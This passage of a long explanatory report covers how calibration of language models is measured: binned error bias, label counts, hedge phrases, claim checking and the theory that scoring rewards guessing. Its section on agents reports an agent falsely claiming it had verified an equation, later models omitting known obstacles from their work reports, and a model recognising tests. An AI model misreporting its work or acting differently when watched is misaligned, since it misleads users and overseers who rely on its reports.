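| 25% or 75% | 0.077 |
| 35% or 65% | 0.085 |
| 45% or 55% | 0.089 |

The bins are equally full, so the expected ECE is the plain average of the gaps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{20}} \approx 0.07$$

An exact calculation with binomial probabilities gives 0.069. A typical test would therefore show a calibration error of about seven percentage points, even though the model has none. This bias grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Twenty bins would raise it to about 0.10. With ten bins, 2,000 answers would lower it to about 0.02, and roughly 10,000 would lower it to 0.01.

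Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same effect in a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, with 200 answers in each. The bias was largest when the true error was smallest, so when a developer improves a model's calibration, the measured error may fall less than the true error.

*Confidence Bench* also used 200 questions and ten equal-width bins. The two lowest model ECEs were 0.067 and 0.069, and the human volunteer scored 0.053, so chance alone could account for much of each figure. The exact chance level depends on how each participant's confidence was spread. Averaging three runs, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did for the models, makes the result more stable but doesn't remove the bias, because every run has it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's ECE of 0.344 is far too high to be due to chance, so a test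 of this size can identify a badly calibrated model, but it can't rank the well-calibrated ones.

Some studies of language models are even smaller. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) used 47 questions and reported an ECE of 0.050 in one condition, with a standard deviation of 0.049 between runs. The paper describes its estimates as "indicative rather than precise" and reports that 0.050 can't be distinguished from the 0.044 measured without reasoning.

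### How many labels a claim needs

A developer may want to check a particular claim, such as whether answers given at 99% confidence really are right 99% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 97%, which means three times as many errors as claimed. The usual sample-size formula sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real shortfall (the power) at 80%. The corresponding points on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84:

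$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}+0.84\sqrt{0.97\times0.03}}{0.99-0.97}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{0.195+0.143}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 286$$

A developer needs roughly 290 labeled answers, all given at 99% confidence, to test whether their accuracy is 99% rather than 97%. The developer would expect about three errors in that sample if accuracy were 99% and about nine if it were 97%. The estimate of 290 uses a normal approximation, which is crude for such small counts, and an exact binomial test needs closer to 340.

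One sample of about 290 labels is affordable, but the result applies only to the mix of questions in that sample. Checking each of ten topics in five languages would take 50 samples, or about 14,500 labels. Even if every claim were true, 50 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and guarding against those would take even more labels.

Large errors take far fewer answers to detect. By the same formula, distinguishing a true accuracy of 70% from a claimed 90% takes about 24 answers. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the number of answers needed to detect overall calibration error varied over a similar range. Detecting a miscalibration of two points took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500, only errors above ten points could be detected reliably.

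### Corrected estimates and adaptive bins

Because chance inflates the estimate by a predictable amount, an analyst can subtract it. Meteorologists devised such a correction for squared calibration error, and Kumar and colleagues analyzed how much data it saves. For a bin with $n_m$ answers, average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_m$, the corrected term is

$$(\text{conf}_m-\text{acc}_m)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}.$$

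Suppose a bin has 20 answers at 80% confidence and 14 are right. The squared gap is 0.10² = 0.010, and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3/19 = 0.011. Subtracting the correction gives a result slightly below zero, so the ten-point gap is no larger than expected from chance. The correction also reduces how many answers are needed for a given relative precision as bins are added, from growth in proportion to the number of bins to growth roughly with its square root, because the remaining errors partly cancel across bins. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds on this estimator to add a margin of error to the ECE figure.

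The correction removes the upward bias from small bins but can't detect errors that cancel out within a bin. It also applies only to squared gaps. For the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, Kumar and colleagues offer only a rule of thumb that worked well in their experiments.

Nixon and colleagues recommend adaptive bins, which vary in width so that each contains the same number of answers. In their tests, changing the number of bins affected the rankings of correction methods less when the bins were adaptive. Roelofs and colleagues confirmed that such bins reduce bias, and proposed using as many as possible as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. On ten image classifiers, their method identified the best way to correct confidence seven times, while standard ECE did so three times.

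Verbalized confidence is in one respect easier to test than token probability. Michael and colleagues found that chat models mostly state multiples of five, so an analyst can give each stated value its own bin. All the answers in a bin then have the same confidence, so overconfidence at one level can't cancel underconfidence at another. Token probabilities can take any value, and two answers rarely share one exactly, so a bin usually has to combine answers with different confidence.

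When confidence values are continuous, no estimator of ECE is reliable in every case. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a precise version of this result for squared ECE. If a model's confidence can take any value in a range around 50%, then for any estimator and any number of answers, some pattern of right and wrong answers makes the estimate off by at least 0.125 on average. In these patterns, accuracy jumps up and down between almost identical confidence values. Accuracy probably varies more smoothly in real models, but a guarantee has to assume that it does. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) derives upper limits on calibration error from such assumptions and finds that weaker assumptions require more data.

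Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, does not use bins. The analyst sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts confidence from outcome (1 or 0) for each answer, and multiplies each difference by its neighbor's. If a model is overconfident around some level, neighboring differences there tend to be negative, so their products are positive on average. In a calibrated model, the products average zero. On average, rankECE does not exceed the true squared ECE, but it can be much lower when accuracy varies very erratically with confidence.

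### Smooth measures and their cost

Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in stated confidence can change ECE abruptly. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally common cases, one that the system always gets wrong and one that it always gets right. If the system states 50% confidence for both, it is perfectly calibrated. If it states 49.9% for the first and 50.1% for the second, its ECE jumps to almost 0.5. With an even number of equal-width bins, a boundary falls at 50% and the estimated ECE shows the jump, while with an odd number, both cases fall in the middle bin and the estimate stays near zero.

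They propose instead to measure distance from calibration, the smallest average change in confidence that would make the system perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is only 0.001. But Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The number of samples needed to estimate it also grows with the number of possible inputs, which is practically unlimited for a chatbot.

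Smooth calibration error is a workable substitute. It multiplies the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer by a weight that may change only gradually with confidence, then takes the largest average that any such weighting can produce. A tiny shift in confidence therefore has only a tiny effect. Estimating the error to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ answers, however many inputs are possible. However, it indicates the true distance from calibration only roughly. Błasiok and colleagues proved that any measure that uses only confidence and outcomes can, in the worst case, fail to distinguish a distance from roughly its square, so a reading of 0.01 could correspond to a distance near 0.1.

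Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, developed a related measure that averages over nearby confidence values with bell-shaped weights and sets the amount of smoothing automatically. They suspect that binned ECE remains popular partly because people can read it off a bar chart, so they designed their measure to accompany a chart too. On *Confidence Bench*, smooth ECE was 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a much wider gap than with ordinary ECE (0.069 and 0.086).

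A more serious objection is that confidence values can be a small distance from calibration and still be disastrous to act on. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two-case example to show this. Suppose an assistant is right three times in four, and states 74.9% confidence when it is right and 75.1% when it is wrong. Moving every value to 75% would make it perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. But a user who accepts only answers with at least 75% confidence would accept every wrong answer and reject every right one. ECE does reveal the problem, with a value of about 0.38.

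One compromise, cutoff calibration error, adds up the differences between outcome and confidence over each interval of confidence values and takes the largest total. It can be estimated efficiently, and a low value guarantees that a user who acts above some confidence threshold could gain little by adjusting the threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover rules that few people would use, such as trusting answers only when confidence is between 20% and 50%. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that smooth calibration error can also support guarantees about decisions, but only after taking its square root, which weakens the guarantee by turning an error of 0.01 into 0.1.

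### Proper scores

The Brier score is a simple average over answers, so it needs no bins and has no upward bias in small samples. It is hard to interpret, however, because it mixes calibration with difficulty and discrimination. For answers given with confidence $p$, of which a share $q$ are right, the expected score is the penalty for miscalibration, $(p-q)^2$, plus a term that depends on difficulty and discrimination, $q(1-q)$. Separating the two terms requires estimating $q$ at each confidence level, which brings back the problem of bins.

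*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that on multiple-choice questions in Chinese, LLaMA-3 had the worst ECE of any language tested, 0.419, but almost the best Brier score outside English, 0.196. A model that always gave 44% confidence and was right 2% of the time would get nearly the same scores. Its confidence would be far too high, but its Brier score would still be low because its answers would almost always be wrong, leaving little uncertainty about the outcome.

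### Errors within groups

Good average calibration can hide large errors for some users. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, 800 in English and 200 in Swahili. If 680 of the English answers and 120 of the Swahili answers are right, overall accuracy is 80% and expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But accuracy is 85% in English and 60% in Swahili, so Swahili speakers get answers that are overconfident by 20 percentage points. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not reveal this error, because ECE would stay close to zero.

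Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a system to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, for example answers in Swahili, answers about medicine, and answers about medicine in Swahili. This is a stronger guarantee for users, but testing it divides the data further. Wang calculates that verifying calibration for a group that makes up 5% of the population takes 20 times as many labels as verifying it for the whole population. Most of the extra labels are needed because only one answer in 20 in a random sample comes from the group. A tester who can select the group's questions directly doesn't need those extra labels, but still needs a full sample for every group.

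Small samples can also exaggerate the calibration error measured within groups. Nixon and colleagues corrected the confidence of a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and reduced its ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. When they measured each type of object separately and averaged the results, the error was still 0.181. Some of that error is surely real, but the ImageNet validation set has only about 50 images for each of its 1,000 types. By the earlier calculation, a perfectly calibrated model with 50 answers spread evenly over ten bins would show an ECE of about 0.14.

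Some differences in calibration between groups are too large to be explained by the number of bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* found much worse calibration in other languages than in English for every number of bins from 5 to 25. LLaMA-3's ECE outside English was about 0.23 with either 10 or 25 bins.

### How far more labels help

Most of these problems shrink as the number of labeled answers grows. With ten evenly filled bins, using all 14,042 MMLU questions would reduce the ECE expected from chance to about 0.008. Choosing which answers to label also helps. Wang describes a method that first finds the confidence levels at which a model is over- or underconfident, then concentrates labels on measuring those gaps. On MMLU, 2,000 labels chosen this way left an average error below 0.01 for all three models tested.

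Collecting enough labels for each language can also be practical. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set a separate confidence threshold for each language in text-classification tasks, aiming for a guarantee that would hold in 90% of cases. The rate achieved typically varied between samples by about three percentage points with 100 labels per language, and by about two with 200. Telling 97% from 99% requires more precision, but this is enough for many uses. However, the labeled examples had to resemble the system's actual traffic. When the thresholds came from a benchmark's official development data, the guarantee held in only 79.8% of cases for Moroccan Arabic.

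The finest calibration checks require more labeled answers as models improve, because errors become rarer. If answers at some confidence level are right 99.9% of the time, a tester needs about 1,000 of them to expect one error. Wang proves that a model's own confidence can't replace labels, because a calibrated system and a miscalibrated one can produce identical confidence values and differ only in which answers are right. Calibration is even harder to measure in live conversations, which have no answer key.

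Statistical limits can therefore explain why published ECE figures disagree, or why a developer can't certify 99% confidence for every small group of users. They don't explain why none of the nine model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed gave any calibration figure, since a developer can always publish a rough estimate with its margin of error.

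## Measuring confidence in open-ended answers and agent work

On a multiple-choice test, the tester has an answer key and can ask the model for its confidence as a number. Ordinary conversations have neither, so a company that wants to measure calibration in live use has to create both. It would sample real conversations, split the answers into separate claims, judge how much confidence each claim conveys, check which claims are true, and repeat the work whenever it updates the model. Each step adds errors, some of which do not shrink with more data.

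### Sampling real conversations

The sample has to come from real use because a model's apparent confidence depends on how people ask. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on statistics that showed a correlation between companies' use of AI and their results but could not establish a cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, 91.7% to 100% of responses avoided a causal conclusion, depending on the model. When it asked for practical advice on the same statistics, only 6.7% to 18.3% did. Some gap is natural because the academic prompts invited caveats, but the evidence was equally weak in both cases. A company that tested its model only on exam-style questions could conclude that the model was careful, even if it was giving business users overconfident answers.

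Real conversations are also private. People tell chatbots about their health, legal troubles and work, and some business contracts bar the vendor from keeping or reading what employees type. Removing identifying details protects users but can remove what a fact-checker needs. For example, a fact-checker can't verify a voter guide written for an address in Wyoming if the address has been removed.

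Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are an easy alternative, but they measure approval rather than accuracy. People who ask a question because they don't know the answer usually can't tell whether the reply is right, so they may give a thumbs-up to a confident false answer and a thumbs-down to an honest "I don't know." In a 2024 study that Okumura reviews, Sharma and colleagues found that users tend to rate answers that match their expectations above accurate ones.

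Reports of specific errors are more useful. For the system card (safety report) on GPT-5.6, OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It removed identifying details and had newer models answer them. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to errors, and cautions that they are "not a representative slice" of use. They also include only errors that somebody noticed, and users are less likely to flag more convincing errors.

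### Splitting answers into claims

A long answer can be partly right, so researchers divide it into "atomic" claims that a checker can verify one at a time. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), each claim has a confidence between 0 and 1 and a label of 1 if true or 0 if false. The Brier score and ECE formulas then work as before, with claims in place of answers.

Suppose a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sprained ankle. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen relieves pain, reduces swelling, and can irritate the stomach, that acetaminophen is another option, and that ibuprofen is "probably" fine with warfarin. The last claim is wrong because taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. Assume that a flat statement conveys 95% confidence and "probably" conveys 70%.

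Average confidence is then 90% and four of the five claims are right, so mean overconfidence is 10 percentage points. Scored as a whole, the answer is wrong because one claim is wrong. If errors are independent, the confidence that all five claims are right is 0.95⁴ × 0.70, or 57%.

| What the tester scores | Confidence | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims, hedge on the wrong one | 90% on average | 80% right | 0.10 |
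| Five claims, hedge on a right one | 90% on average | 80% right | 0.20 |
| The whole answer | 57% | Wrong | 0.33 |
| Only the claim about warfarin, with the hedge | 70% | Wrong | 0.49 |

The original answer was wrong about warfarin, which is what the patient asked about, and leaned toward "yes", even though it looks mostly right and sensibly hedged when judged claim by claim. In the second row, the chatbot instead puts "probably" on the acetaminophen claim and states flatly that ibuprofen is fine with warfarin. The average confidence and accuracy stay the same, but the Brier score doubles because the hedge is now on a true claim instead of the false one.

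Across many answers, measured calibration also depends on whether the unit is a single claim or the whole answer. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims is entirely right only 77% of the time. A reader who takes the tone to mean 95% confidence in the whole answer would overestimate its chance of being entirely right by 18 percentage points, even though the confidence in each claim was perfectly calibrated.

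Padding also raises claim-level scores. Adding five obvious facts about ibuprofen would raise the share of correct claims from 80% to 90% without helping the patient. A company could weight claims by importance, but someone would have to judge what was important in each conversation. Missing caveats are also hard to score. When a chatbot presents a rule that applies only in England as if it covered the whole UK, as happened in Full Fact's tests, the checker has to decide whether the claim is false or incomplete.

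### What a hedge conveys

The 70% for "probably" was an assumption, and no study can supply a fixed number to replace it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* compared 19 models with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of how people interpret such words. People's answers for "possible" averaged about 37%, but few were close to that average because they split between values near zero and values near 50%. The models averaged about 51%. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%, so a tester can't work out one from the other.

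A company could still convert hedges to numbers using average human ratings. In *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 phrases from earlier psychological research, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include such phrases in their answers, then looked up each phrase's number in the table. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on grade-school math problems. Both models are old by now. The test also measured discrimination, so even the good results don't show that the hedges were calibrated.

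Duan and colleagues then estimated a new value for each phrase from how often a model's answers were right when it used that phrase. The new values predicted errors better, which helps developers, but users still read the phrases in the ordinary way. If answers containing "possible" were right 80% of the time and readers took the word to mean 40%, the product would be underconfident by 40 points on those answers. To measure calibration as users experience it, a company has to compare the confidence readers infer from a phrase with how often answers containing it are right.

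Human readers are slow and expensive, so a company would probably have a language model assign a probability to each hedge. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, by Belem and colleagues, found that models give the same phrase a higher probability when it is attached to a statement they judge to be true. People do this too, but much less. A model acting as judge would therefore tend to give "probably" a higher number on true claims than on false ones, which would make the hedges seem more informative than they are to a person who doesn't know the answer.

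Models may also make errors by choosing the wrong words even when they have the right probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a July 2026 study, tested this with nine models. Each prompt contained 100 simulated predictions of an event such as a flood. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

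On the likelihood phrases, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and no other model scored above 0.78. The score measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities, with a penalty for phrases it never uses. The study calls this calibration, but its separate comparison with expert definitions of the phrases is closer to the usual meaning of the term. In that comparison, GPT-5.4 was off by about eight percentage points on average, and all nine models tended to overstate likelihood.

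On the certainty phrases, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40, though most of the others were small. The models kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" however much the predictions varied. Supplying the summary statistics didn't help, which suggests the models had trouble choosing words rather than doing arithmetic. But the test was harsh, because a model lost marks for never using "completely uncertain". By the study's own formula, the simulated predictions had a standard deviation of at most about seven points, so that phrase suited none of them. When the researchers ranked the predictions by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. For GPT-5.4 at least, a lack of suitable words for likelihood doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a real conversation, it would also have to estimate the probability, which the study supplied.

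*Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes linguistic calibration, which Band and colleagues proposed in 2024 for long answers. A reader studies the answer and then makes predictions with probabilities. If those predictions are calibrated, the answer conveyed the right amount of confidence. This method avoids assigning numbers to words, and it accounts for the tone of the whole text and for what it leaves out. But the result also depends on the reader. Users tend to overestimate chatbots' accuracy, so a well-hedged answer could still produce overconfident predictions.

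### Finding out what is true

Many of a chatbot's claims can't be checked when it makes them, and some can never be checked. The outcome of a medical treatment may take months to appear, and the user may never report it. Advice about a quarrel with a landlord depends on facts that only the people involved know. Competent checkers disagree on contested questions. If a company leaves these claims out, it measures calibration mostly on settled facts, where a model is more likely to be right and may even be underconfident.

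When claims have public answers, automatic checking makes it manageable to label large numbers of them. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports generating 300 long answers in each of eight categories that reference works cover well, such as biographies and landmarks, and using GPT-4o to label every claim. Stable estimates required several hundred answers per category.

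In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues measured how reliable such checking can be. Their system, SAFE, uses a language model to split an answer into claims and look each one up with a search engine. On about 16,000 claims, it agreed with human raters 72% of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. That implies SAFE was wrong on at least about 7% of all claims (0.28 × 0.24), since it may also have been wrong on some where it agreed with the raters.

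An error rate of 7% would be tolerable for ranking models, but it distorts calibration. If a share $q$ of claims is true and the checker mislabels a share $e$ of both true and false claims, the measured accuracy is

$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e.$$

If 95% of claims are right, a checker with $e = 0.07$ would mark 88.7% as correct. A perfectly calibrated product would therefore appear overconfident by six points, and labeling more claims would not help. The distortion is largest at high confidence, where companies most need precision. Experts could recheck a random subset to estimate $e$, and the company could then solve the formula for $q$. This works only if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the product's. A checker trained on similar text may make the same mistakes as the product and mark its wrong answers as correct, which would hide overconfidence.

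### Repeating the work for each model

A model update changes both the wording and the accuracy of answers, so old measurements may no longer apply. Companies also want results before release, when there are no live conversations with the new model. OpenAI simulates them by taking the start of real ChatGPT conversations with the old model and having the new model write the next response. Another model then checks the response for faults. The checking model can also read the new model's reasoning, so it can flag uncertainty that the final answer leaves out.

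OpenAI calls one of these faults "concealed uncertainty". In the simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresented whether it had completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI did not correct for testing many kinds of fault at once, so chance could explain some of the changes. The rates it estimated by simulating GPT-5.5 differed from those in the model's actual use by a median factor of 1.5. A fault that occurred 100 times in 100,000 responses might be estimated at 67 or 150. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of this error, since both use the same method.

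OpenAI can evidently monitor something close to conveyed confidence in near-live use, which weakens the view that developers can't see the problem. But the rate of concealed uncertainty doesn't measure calibration, because it misses false claims that the model made with no doubt in its reasoning, and these mislead users just as badly.

Trends over several releases are harder to follow because the measuring tools also change. OpenAI had altered its simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 system card that it could not fairly check that card's forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that graders and datasets for its safety tests change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores with those in earlier cards. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI also revised GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had set up the evaluation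 incorrectly. A company could limit such problems by keeping one old grader and one old sample in use alongside the new ones, but it would have to run everything twice.

### Agents' reports of their work

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. It seldom gives a probability that its work is correct, and instead finishes with a report such as "done" or "all tests pass", which a user will naturally read as close to certain.

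An agent could be perfectly calibrated about each step and still be badly overconfident when it reports that the task is done, because errors compound over the steps. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right would complete a 20-step task correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming that errors are independent and it never corrects any. Real agents catch some mistakes by running tests, which raises the figure, but an early mistake can also lead to others.

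A company can check some of these reports more easily than a chatbot's answers, because it can rerun the tests. But a passing result covers only what the tests check, and the agent may have written the tests itself. In an internal case OpenAI describes, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged this claim, the script turned out to have inserted the known result. A reader of the draft could not have detected this without examining the code.

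A company also has to define success, and the definition varies with the kind of work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One task is to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the scan time and the right blood tests, apply the medical criteria, cite its evidence, and give a verdict with a stated confidence. A tester could count a right verdict based on the wrong blood test as a success or a failure, and that choice would change the measured calibration. The test also accepts two kinds of "indeterminate" verdict, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity.

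Two agents with nearly the same accuracy needed different amounts of supervision, so a company choosing between them by accuracy alone would have missed a large difference in staff time. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the audits right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

A report can also mislead by omission. If an agent says it has compiled a company's sales figures but doesn't mention that one region's file was missing, every sentence may be true, yet the user will think the total is complete. Claim-level scoring would give this report full marks. A tester can catch such omissions by planting an obstacle and checking whether the report mentions it, but in live work nobody knows the obstacles in advance.

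OpenAI found this fault in its newest models in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to the system card, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models knew about these obstacles. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. The fault had grown worse from one model to the next, even though OpenAI could measure it and partly fix it with a simple change. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so its reports in live use may be less complete than its test results suggest.

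### What outside testers lack

Token probabilities give a developer a second measure of the model's confidence. Several methods for scoring individual claims, including most of those in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, calculate confidence from them. A developer can record these probabilities for every live response with little overhead, then search for claims that the model worded firmly but generated with low probability. Vendors often withhold these probabilities from outsiders, who can only ask a question repeatedly and count how often each claim recurs. Estimating a recurrence rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 repetitions. The answers may not be comparable if the chatbot searches the web or remembers earlier conversations.

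Outsiders can measure the confidence that users see with just the text of the answers and a way to check them. Diagnosing errors is harder without token probabilities, because an auditor who finds a confident false claim can't easily tell whether the model's internal signals also favored it or whether the doubt was lost in the wording. The developer can investigate that and also has the real conversations and the model's reasoning, so measurement is much harder for outside critics than for the company that decides whether to release the product.

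## The theoretical argument that scoring and markets reward guessing

Developers can measure much of their products' overconfidence, so the difficulty of measuring it doesn't fully explain why it persists. They may also have reasons to let their models guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, makes the best-known formal argument for this view. It argues that pretraining leads to some false statements even when the training data contain none, and that benchmarks then reward models for guessing instead of abstaining. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, responded to the preprint by arguing that a company that made its chatbot admit doubt would lose users and pay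 more for computing.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. Let $V$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $E$ the set of plausible statements that are errors. In an imaginary test, half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are errors picked at random from $E$. A language model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem is

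$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misjudges on the "is it valid?" test.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when a question has many wrong answers.
- $\delta$ compares the model's output with the training text. It is the difference in how often each contains statements that the model rates above $1/|E|$.

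To prove the theorem, Kalai and colleagues separate two kinds of misjudgment. In one, the model assigns an error a probability above $1/|E|$ and so generates it more often than that. Because each error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, these errors are at least twice as common in the model's output.

The model can also give valid statements too low a probability. Let $B$ be all the statements to which it gives a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and let $p(B)$ be the share of the training text that falls in $B$. The misjudged valid statements make up $p(B)/2$ of the test. The model's output falls in $B$ at least $p(B)-\delta$ of the time. Valid statements in $B$ account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of all output, because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the rest of the output in $B$ must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

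Suppose a model must give the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data, and it assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

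The factor of two arises because valid statements make up half of the test. Xing's essay attributes it instead to mistakes that accumulate as a model writes word by word, but the proof would also apply to a system that produced whole statements at once.

The bound also covers mistakes that don't involve obscure facts. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. V3 presumably had similar training data but was a worse model for this task, partly because language models read tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than single letters.

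### What δ measures

Kalai and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration, but it is much weaker than expected calibration error (ECE). It tests calibration at only one threshold, and it concerns the probability of a piece of text rather than the confidence a user sees. A model that gave every possible statement the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero, even though its probabilities would not distinguish true statements from false ones.

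Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero. Let $A$ be the statements the model rates above the threshold, $\hat p(A)$ the share of its output that falls in $A$, and $p(A)$ the corresponding share of the training text. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, show what happens if the model multiplies its probabilities for $A$ by $1+\alpha$ and rescales the total to one. The training loss changes by

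$$\log\bigl(1+\alpha\,\hat p(A)\bigr) - p(A)\log(1+\alpha).$$

At $\alpha=0$, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$, whose size is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss. So if the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments, $\delta$ should be small once training reaches a minimum.

The theorem can explain where false statements come from, but not why a product states them confidently. The model in the birthday example could present its chosen date as a fact or as a wild guess. If it gave each date a confidence of 1 in 365, its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated even though nearly all its answers were wrong.

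A model can also avoid errors by abstaining. If the training text always gives a date and the model always writes "I don't know", its error rate is zero, but $\delta$ is 1 because its output looks nothing like the training text. The word "calibrated" in the title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), refers to this match between a model's text probabilities and its training data, so the title doesn't mean that an honest product must make things up.

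Xing calls hallucinations (plausible false statements) "mathematically inevitable", but Kalai and colleagues make that claim only about base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers what it can from a database of answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Vempala (2025) said in a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

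### Facts that appear once in the training data

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by reading them. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training data alone. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, each pairing a question with an answer or an "I don't know". A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. If $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, then with at least 99% probability

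$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} \;-\; \delta.$$

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once, the singleton rate, to estimate how often the next item would be new. If 20% of the birthdays in a body of text appear only once, about 20% of further mentions will probably concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model that continues in the same style will supply dates for those people too, and nearly all will be wrong. In the researchers' example, a 20% singleton rate implies errors on at least 20% of birthday facts.

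That 20% leaves out the correction terms, which matter more for smaller training sets. With a $\delta$ of zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for one million.

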